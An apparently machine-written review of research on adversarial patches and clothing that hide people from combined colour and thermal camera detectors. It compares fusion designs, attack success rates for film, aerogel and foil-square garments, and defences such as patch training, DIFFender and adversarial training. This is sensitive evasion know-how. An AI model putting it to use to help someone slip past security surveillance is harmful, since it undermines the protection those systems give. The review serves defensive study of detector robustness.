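Early fusion combines the colour and thermal images before any analysis. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and the thermal image adds a fourth. A single network then detects people in the combined image. The attacker has only one score to lower, but that score depends on both colour and heat, so a pattern that alters only one leaves the network with evidence from the other.

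In mid-fusion, one part of the network calculates features from the colour image, another calculates features from the thermal image, and a later part merges them and draws the boxes. The attacker has to spoil the merged features, so distorting the colour features may not be enough if the thermal ones still clearly indicate a person. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* that mid-fusion was generally more accurate than early fusion, even when the two cameras were poorly aligned.

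Late fusion runs a complete detector on each image and merges the boxes that overlap. If the software keeps the higher of the two scores, the attacker has to push both below the threshold. If it averages them, one very low score can be enough. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, average 0.55, which is below a threshold of 0.6. Chen and colleagues proposed a rule under which agreement between the cameras raises the score. If the only options are "person" and "background", and both are equally likely beforehand, the rule is:

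fused score = a × b / (a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b))

Here a and b are the two detectors' scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. If one detector draws no box, the other's score stays the same. A low-scoring box can therefore help an attacker more than no box. For example, a thermal score of 0.7 stays at 0.7 if the visible detector finds nothing, but falls to 0.37 if the visible detector draws a box with a score of 0.2.

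Independent detectors each analyse one camera's image, and no program merges their bounding boxes. The attacker has to defeat both detectors at once if the operator responds to an alarm from either camera, but only one if the operator waits for both to agree.

### Transparent film over a printed pattern

Researchers at KAIST in South Korea first tried placing a printed patch and a thermal patch side by side, which doubled the size. Kim, Yu and Ro (2023), in *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, instead covered parts of a printed pattern with transparent window film that contains very thin layers of metal. The film emits little heat, with an emissivity of 0.06 for one type and 0.4 for another, but a colour camera can still record the print underneath. Together with the uncovered print, the two films give the thermal pattern three levels of brightness.

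The film lets through about 70% of visible light, so about 30% is lost on each pass. Light passes through the film once to reach the print and again on the way back, so the film may dim the print by close to half.

Kim and colleagues tested the coating digitally against a mid-fusion detector, with patches of equal size. The table gives the detector's average precision (AP):

| Attack | Surveillance images | Driving images |
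|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 76.3% |
| Visible pattern only | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Thermal pattern only | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Side-by-side patch | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| Film over print | 12.1% | 19.5% |

On the surveillance images, the visible pattern lowered AP by 11.2 percentage points and the thermal pattern by 13.5. Using both lowered it by 82.3 points, more than three times the sum of the two. When only one image was attacked, the other evidently made up for most of the damage. Half of the surveillance images show night scenes, in which the detector probably relied mainly on heat, so a visible pattern might do more damage in a test on daytime images only.

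The team also made a suit from the coated fabric and filmed a person turning around in it 6.5 metres from the cameras. The published frames show the suit hiding the wearer from several directions.

### One outline for both cameras

A patch can work through its shape alone, without a printed pattern, if both cameras can record that shape. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, used white aerogel, which contrasts with darker clothes in a colour image and looks cold in a thermal one. They formed each patch's outline by joining movable points with a smooth curve, then searched for the best outline by differential evolution, using only the detectors' scores.

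Such a search can easily produce a patch that defeats one detector and leaves the other working. Wei and colleagues therefore calculated the progress against each detector separately:

progress = (original score − current score) / (original score − threshold)

Progress reaches 1 when the score falls to the threshold. Suppose both scores start at 0.9, the threshold is 0.7, and a design lowers the visible score to 0.5 and the thermal score to 0.8. Its progress is 2 in the visible image and 0.5 in the thermal image. The search ranks each design by the lower of its two progress values, which here is 0.5. When the researchers ranked designs by the sum of the two values instead, the success rate fell from 73% to 51%.

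In digital tests on 120 pedestrians, the attack succeeded in 73.33% of cases against YOLOv3 and 69.17% against Faster R-CNN. This measure is strict because an attack counts as a success only if the visible and thermal detectors both miss the same person. Simple shapes such as circles and squares in the same places worked in only 5% of cases. However, the computer had fitted each outline to one pedestrian, as with the same group's thermal patch.

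In video footage, the patches hid a person four metres away in 73.5% of frames when filmed from the front, but in 46.5% when filmed from 30 degrees to the side. Outdoors, the rate was 57%.

### Each square is either fabric or foil

Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua wanted clothing that worked from every side and did not dim its print. They divided a shirt and trousers into 25-millimetre squares, each made of either printed fabric, which can be any colour and shows the body's warmth, or aluminium film, which is always silvery and looks cold to a thermal camera. They tested arrangements of the squares on a 3D model with matching visible and thermal surfaces, built much like the model for the aerogel coat.

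The design makes the print brighter but limits the patterns it can use. A foil square cannot carry a colour, and the thermal pattern has only two levels of brightness. Having fewer levels can weaken the attack. In digital tests by Kim and colleagues, AP fell by 82.3 points with three levels and by 59.2 with two.

It also makes the pattern harder to optimise, because the computer can no longer choose colour and heat separately. For each square it stores the printed colour and a number p, which is 1 for fabric and 0 for foil:

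square = p × (printed colour, body heat) + (1 − p) × (foil colour, foil heat)

The computer can calculate whether a little more red would lower the detector's score because colours can change gradually, but it cannot do this for a yes-or-no choice. The simplest remedy is to allow values of p between 0 and 1 and round them at the end, but this makes the computer design for materials that do not exist. Suppose p is 0.6, the printed fabric has a red value of 200 and the foil has one of 150. The simulated square has a red value of 180 and a temperature between those of fabric and foil. The computer adjusts the colours to suit this blend, and rounding p to 1 then changes the square's colour and temperature.

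Zhu and colleagues solved the problem by randomly choosing, in each round, which of the two kinds of adjustment each square gets. For about 70% of the squares, the computer rounds p to 0 or 1 and adjusts only the colours, so the colours adapt to materials that a tailor can use. For the other 30%, it keeps the colours fixed and adjusts only p, which can still take values between 0 and 1. Because the selection changes every round, every square gets both kinds of adjustment many times.

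In digital tests, the random alternation raised the success rate to 99 to 100%, from 46 to 88% with simple rounding, depending on the detector. Gumbel-Softmax, the method behind the AdvDyn array, reached 23 to 88%. The best alternative was another standard method, which rounds p in the simulation but ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments. It reached 87 to 97%.

### From 99.6% in simulation to 71.0% on film

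For the digital tests, the researchers placed the clothed model in 500 pairs of street images. They then filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. The first three detectors in the table come from the work of Chen and colleagues, and the independent pair consists of two versions of YOLOv11. The figures are the shares of cases in which the detector missed the person:

| Detector | Digital, optimised | Filmed, ordinary clothes | Filmed, random pattern | Filmed, unified patch | Filmed, optimised |
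|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Mid-fusion | 100.0% | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 99.8% | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Independent, visible | 98.8% | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Independent, thermal | 99.4% | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The headline rates of 99.6% and 71.0% are averages of the two columns for the optimised clothing. This clothing eliminated 57 to 75% of detections compared with ordinary clothes.

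The comparison with the unified patch is somewhat unfair. Wei and colleagues designed the patch for views from the front, but the cameras filmed from all sides while the volunteers held it.

In simulation, the clothing worked from every direction and at all distances tested, from 2.5 to 20 metres. The filmed tests also covered every direction, at distances of 2 to 15 metres, but the published rates are averages over all directions and distances, so it is unclear whether the failures were concentrated at long range, where the aerogel coat did badly.

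### Detectors the pattern was not designed for

The researchers tested transfer with one more detector of each fusion type. These are the digital success rates:

| Pattern optimised for | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 95.4% | 67.8% | 96.2% | 48.6% |
| Mid-fusion | 92.4% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 70.6% |
| Late fusion | 91.2% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
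| Independent pair | 87.0% | 42.0% | 78.6% | 70.4% |
| All four types | 94.8% | 76.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

Most patterns transferred well even to a different fusion type. The independent YOLOv11 pair was an exception: patterns made for fused detectors worked against it in at most 1% of cases. The same patterns hid the wearer from the other independent pair, two versions of Deformable DETR, in 49 to 92% of cases, so independence cannot be the main reason they failed against YOLOv11. The choice of detector seems to matter at least as much as how the system combines the cameras.

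Optimising for all four types at once raised the rate against the YOLOv11 pair to 96.2%, but that pair was then one of the detectors used in the optimisation. The combined pattern did little better than the best single-type pattern against the early- and late-fusion detectors, which were not used in the optimisation. These two detectors follow a 2016 design, and the comparison includes no random pattern, so some of the high rates may be due to weak detectors.

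### Why the clothing works less well on film

Zhu and colleagues do not explain the gap between the digital and the filmed results. The foil is a likely cause, because the simulation gives it a single measured brightness in thermal images, whereas real foil reflects its surroundings. The volunteers appeared in groups of two to four, so some of the foil probably reflected body heat.

Heat cannot be the whole explanation, because the success rate fell by 38 percentage points against the visible detector, slightly more than the 35 points against the thermal one. Some causes must affect both images. Real cloth folds, arms cover parts of the pattern, and people in a group hide parts of one another. Distance also blurs the squares. At 15 metres, a 25-millimetre square is only two or three pixels wide in a thermal camera that records 640 pixels across a 24-degree view.

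The simulation may exaggerate how much any mixture of print and foil, even an unoptimised one, disturbs a detector. In simulation, the random pattern raised the early-fusion detector's miss rate from 0.2% to 15.6%. On film, the pattern had almost no effect, with a miss rate of 15.6% compared with 15.2% for ordinary clothes.

The detectors may have missed some people in ordinary clothes because the visible and thermal images were misaligned. The researchers filmed with a phone and a separate thermal camera, which view the scene from slightly different positions. The three fused detectors missed 15 to 20% of people in ordinary clothes, while the independent ones, which do not need aligned images, missed 9 to 12%. The detectors differ in design too, so alignment is only one possible reason for the gap.

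### Silver squares on a shirt

The clothing is easy for people to notice. It combines a bright computer-generated print with a grid of shiny squares and covers both the upper body and the legs. Zhu and colleagues did not test how passers-by or guards react.

Other designers have tried to avoid this problem. The heated shirt by Long and colleagues looks plain black until the wearer switches it on. Zhu, Ming and colleagues, who made the rust-like patch for vehicles, argue that patches meant to work on both visible and thermal cameras tend to be conspicuous because they need extreme colour contrasts to show up clearly enough in the infrared image.

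Foil would stand out less if it were dark, but ordinary paint emits heat well and would make the foil look as warm as the fabric. A suitable coating would have to absorb visible light and let thermal radiation through. Huang and colleagues assume in their simulation that a coating can darken aluminium without raising its emissivity above about 0.15.

### Whether two cameras still make the attack harder

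A second camera clearly helps against an attacker who has prepared for only one. The best evidence is the test by Kim and colleagues, because it changed only the attack and kept the same detector. *Adversarial Patch Generation for Visual-Infrared Dense Prediction Tasks via Joint Position-Color Optimization* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports that patches made for visible images lose some of their effect on models that use both bands. That study covered crowd counting and related tasks rather than person detectors, and its own patch, optimised for both visible and infrared images, worked against several models.

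Results from other fields follow the same pattern. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) combined a camera with lidar and found that fused models withstood attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor models did, most clearly when the attack altered the whole camera image or the lidar data. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) tested networks that read two kinds of image made from financial data. Late fusion usually limited the damage when the attacker altered one input, but performance fell faster when both were altered. The comparison with cameras is loose because an attacker has to use real materials to change a camera's images.

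Fusion also improves detection when nobody is attacking, as Bie and colleagues found with their pedestrian detector.

The benefit of a second camera is harder to measure when the attacker prepares for both. The attacker needs a pattern that works in both bands, which means giving up some control over each. But the aerogel coat hid people from a single thermal detector in 77 to 80% of cases, not far above the 71.0% for the foil clothing against paired cameras. The two studies used different detectors and confidence thresholds, so the difference is weak evidence of a second camera's value. A fair test would attack the same detector design with one camera and with two, using the best pattern for each.

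Combining images also creates a weakness, because the software has to match each object in one image with the same object in the other. According to Zhu, Ming and colleagues, detectors that correct for misalignment treat it as a shift of the whole image, and can fail when a single object is out of place. *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026), a study of drone detection, suggests that late fusion could handle misaligned sensors better than early fusion.

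Independent detectors avoid the matching problem, but their protection depends on how the operator combines their results. In the filmed tests by Zhu and colleagues, the visible detector missed the wearer in 61.2% of cases and the thermal one in 64.4%. The researchers do not report how often both failed, but the two rates put the figure between 25.6% and 61.2%. If the failures were unrelated, it would be about 39%, so a system that accepted an alarm from either camera would catch the wearer in about 61% of cases. Requiring both cameras to agree, perhaps to reduce false alarms, would make the attack easier, because the system would miss the wearer in at least 64.4% of cases, and in about 86% if the failures were unrelated.

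## Software defences for thermal detectors

Many thermal cameras work without a visible-light camera beside them, and no filter can protect them the way an IR-cut filter protects an ordinary camera. An IR-cut filter works because an ordinary camera does not need the attacker's near-infrared light. Chen and colleagues point out that a thermal camera needs the radiation that comes from the objects themselves, and a cold patch changes the image by reducing that radiation. A filter that blocked this radiation would remove the person from the image along with the patch. The defence therefore has to come from the detection software or from another sensor.

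### Training on random patches

In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first defence against patch attacks on infrared detection. They add artificial patches to the training images so that the detector learns to recognise people who are partly covered. One of the team, Isao Echizen, had earlier co-invented the Privacy Visor.

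The computer places a random number of squares on each image, with random sizes, angles and positions. It makes each square black, fills it with noise or inverts the brightness inside it. The detector learns to find both the people and the squares, using this score:

loss = 0.9 × error on people + 0.1 × error on patches

A mistake about a person therefore counts nine times as much as an equal mistake about a patch. Training takes no longer than usual. The team tested the method on YOLOv5 and measured average precision (AP):

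| Test | Ordinary training | Random patches | Random patches, detector also locates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 92.0% | 91.9% | 93.6% |
| Random noise patch | 64.4% | 84.1% | 80.8% |
| Detailed pattern designed for visible light | 20.7% | 50.9% | 79.0% |
| Hot and cold pastes (HOTCOLD Block) | 36.2% | 65.8% | 76.4% |
| Aerogel patch with a learned outline | 50.1% | 93.5% | 91.3% |

The detector had not seen any of the last three attacks during training. Learning to locate patches helped most against the detailed pattern, which is hard to reproduce in heat, and did not help against the learned outlines. With the pastes, AP was only about four points lower than with random noise. Strack and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors come from covering the body, not from the design of the patch.

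The paper also reports that the training improves detection when there is no patch. The gain was 1.6 points on a test set of 84 images, but AP on the second set stayed at about 98%. The training at least did not measurably worsen detection on images without a patch.

All these tests were digital. Strack and colleagues do not say whether they redesigned the attacks to beat the new detector, but they made 97 outlined patches, one for each image in the second set, which suggests that they reused the same patches against every detector. The AP figures also do not measure how many people a security system with a fixed threshold would find.

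Zhu and colleagues had much less success with a similar defence against their aerogel coat. Training YOLOv9 on images with random black patches lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 86.4% to 77.2%. They added patches to just 10% of the training images, because adding them to 20 or 30% lowered AP on normal images by more than 10%. The coat may also be harder to defend against than a few separate patches, because its 36 squares cover much of the body.

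### Finding the patch and painting over it

*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIFFender, a program meant to remove the patch before the detector processes the image. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones.

DIFFender adds noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it twice, once guided by a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once by an empty prompt. The two results mostly agree in ordinary parts of the image but differ where there is a patch, probably because patches look unlike the images the model was trained on. DIFFender repeats this three times and averages the differences. If they are 0.30, 0.42 and 0.36 at one pixel, the average is 0.36, and a threshold of 0.25 would mark that pixel as part of the patch. DIFFender then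 slightly enlarges the marked area and uses the same diffusion model to paint over it.

DIFFender's model learned mainly from visible-light images, so it can spoil a thermal image by adding something that does not belong there. With the original version of DIFFender, YOLOv3 missed 42% of people who wore no patch. Wei and colleagues reduced the share missed to 7% by adding a prompt element learned from ten infrared images and training terms that favour even temperatures and accurate edges.

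They tested the infrared version on 128 images of people whom the detector normally recognised with high confidence. These are the shares of people that the detector missed:

| Detector and attack | No defence | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, no patch | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| YOLOv3, learned outline | 84.4% | 14.8% |
| YOLOv3, unified visible-thermal patch | 89.1% | 10.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, no patch | 0.0% | 5.5% |
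| Faster R-CNN, learned outline | 86.7% | 17.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, unified visible-thermal patch | 78.1% | 19.5% |

DIFFender also worked on filmed patches. It lowered the unified patch's success rate from 76.6% to 19.5% when filmed from the front, and from 53.9% to 28.9% when filmed from 30 degrees to the side. The defence was less effective from the side, even though the attack was weaker there.

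The errors on normal images matter because few people wear adversarial patches. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 wear the unified patch. Based on the YOLOv3 figures, DIFFender would help the detector find about eight more of those 10, but the detector would miss about 69 of the other 990. Wei and colleagues suggest painting only when the first step finds a patch. This would save time but would not prevent damage when that step mistakes something else for a patch.

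Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, with DIFFender lowering their coat's success rate by only about 10 points, to 76.1%. They used the original paper's official code, which may be the version for visible images. Wei's group had designed both patches used in its own thermal tests. An independent test of the infrared version on several kinds of patch would help settle the disagreement.

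### Why simple cleaning misses cold patches

Many older defences remove fine detail, because adversarial patches for visible light often consist of sharp, colourful texture. If neighbouring pixels alternate between 0 and 200, blurring turns them all into roughly 100 and destroys the pattern. A cold patch in a thermal image might have a value of 60 throughout, so blurring softens its edge but leaves its interior and overall shape unchanged.

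Reducing the number of grey levels fails for a similar reason. Zhu and colleagues reduced 256 levels to 64, merging each group of four neighbouring levels into one. A cold patch is usually much more than four levels darker than the body, so it still stands out. This method lowered the coat's success rate by 3.9 points, and a smoothing filter lowered it by 4.5 points. Wei and colleagues found that smoothing lowered the success rate of the learned outline by less than one point.

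Total variation minimisation, which rebuilds an image with less variation between neighbouring pixels, worked better in some cases. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it lowered the learned outline's success rate from 86.7% to 47.7% against Faster R-CNN, but only from 84.4% to 73.4% against YOLOv3. It also made YOLOv3 miss 10.2% of people without a patch.

Painting over the patch should avoid the problem with smooth areas, but the program then has to replace the missing part of the body convincingly. Hu and colleagues tested an older painting method against their universal cold patch, and it lowered the patch's success rate from 86.2% to 66.1%. They suggest that the method removed part of the patch but failed to restore the heat pattern that the detector needs, or even damaged it. They call the method "non-blind", which usually means that the program already knows which area to repair. If so,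 the defence failed even though it didn't have to find the patch. Hu and colleagues conclude that restoration-style defences are insufficient against their patch, but they tested only this one, not DIFFender.

### Adversarial training

Training the detector on attacked images has given very different results in the thermal band:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Aerogel patch with a learned outline, 2023 | 93.6% | 64.6% |
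| Aerogel coat, Zhu and colleagues | 86.4% | 75.1% |
| Universal cold patch, Hu and colleagues | 86.2% | 28.2% |
| Universal cold patch, redesigned after the training | 86.2% | 36.9% |

The amount of attacked training data probably explains part of the difference. Hu and colleagues used five attacked images for every clean one, whereas Zhu and colleagues used one for every nine clean images. Hu and colleagues do not report how well their retrained detector finds people without patches, which is an important omission given how much accuracy Zhu and colleagues' detector lost with a far smaller share of patched images.

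The last row of the table comes from one of the few thermal tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence. Hu and colleagues ran their search again on the retrained detector, and the success rate rose by about nine points, to 36.9%. The search was small, with 50 candidate designs and at most ten rounds, and it used only the detector's scores. An attacker with white-box access or more time might do better.

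Strack and colleagues also compared their random patches with adversarial training. They generated a new adversarial pattern every 15 rounds, which made training take five times as long. The detector's AP against the hot and cold pastes was then 74 to 79%, about the same as the 76% from training with random patches. Training lasted 50 rounds, so it can have included only three or four different adversarial patterns, and a larger variety might have worked better.

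### Using the order of temperatures

A person's temperature varies less than the weather does, so a defence could use knowledge of how warm things normally look. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built this idea into adversarial training in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*. Exact brightness changes with the weather and the camera, so they used which kinds of object look brighter than others, such as people compared with cars, because this order is often more stable.

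For each training image, the computer ranks the kinds of object by average brightness, first using the correct boxes and then using the boxes the detector has drawn. It compares the two rankings with this formula:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (K × (K² − 1))

K is the number of kinds of object. If there are three and the detector's boxes swap two neighbours in the ranking, the differences are 0, 1 and 1, and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The computer then sets how much the image counts in training:

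weight = 1 − log(0.5 × ρ + 1)

A perfect ranking gives a weight of 0.59 and the swapped ranking gives 0.78, so the detector learns more from images where its boxes produce the wrong order. A second weight is larger for images whose kinds of object have a stable order.

The method worked well against faint noise that changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Under one such attack, YOLOv8's AP was 11.8% after ordinary training, 61.3% after an existing form of adversarial training and 69.9% when Zhao and colleagues added the temperature ranking. On normal images, adversarial training lowered AP from 81.6% to 71.2%, and adding the ranking raised it only to 73.9%.

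The ranking helped much less against the aerogel patch with a learned outline, which succeeded in 65.6% of cases with the ranking and 71.4% without it. The detector had trained on faint noise across the whole image, which is very different from a solid cold area on a person's chest. The method also applies only during training, so the finished detector does not check whether a person's temperature is plausible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that extreme air temperatures can change the order of brightness and weaken the method.

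### Informed attackers and real footage

The defences have had few of the tests that matter most for practical use:

| Defence | Attack adapted to the defence? | Patch filmed on a real person? |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches, Strack and colleagues | Not stated | No |
| DIFFender, Wei and colleagues | Only in visible images | Yes |
| Nine defences, Zhu and colleagues | No | No |
| Adversarial training, Hu and colleagues | Yes | No |
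| Painting over the patch, Hu and colleagues | Not stated | No |
| Temperature ranking, Zhao and colleagues | Not stated for the patch | No |

In visible images, DIFFender held up fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked. Wei and colleagues let the attacker calculate how each change to the patch would affect the whole process, using approximations for steps such as the threshold. Two such attacks reduced an undefended image classifier's accuracy from 100% to 0% and 8%. With DIFFender, accuracy was 88% and 72%. This may not hold for thermal images, where patches have less texture for the program to find.

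Zhu and colleagues tested nine defences, including DIFFender, adversarial training and random patches, and none lowered the coat's success rate by more than 11.3 points. The attacker had not adapted the coat's pattern to any of these defences, so the defences performed poorly even in an easy test. Defences are still hard to rank across papers because test methods differ. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), a paper on a new kind of thermal patch, describes earlier evaluations as inconsistent and proposes a standard set of measures.

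Other defences might suit thermal images, but none of these tests included them. A model could look for separate body parts, since a coat or chest patch leaves the head warm and visible. Zhao and colleagues describe part-based models for visible images and say such methods remain under-explored in infrared. Tracking could carry a detection over from earlier frames, but this would not help if the attacker had stayed hidden since the first frame.

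A certified defence such as PatchCleanser could protect against an informed attacker only if its mask covered the whole attack. That might be possible for a single cold patch on the chest. A mask large enough to cover all the visible squares on the aerogel coat would also hide most of the person.
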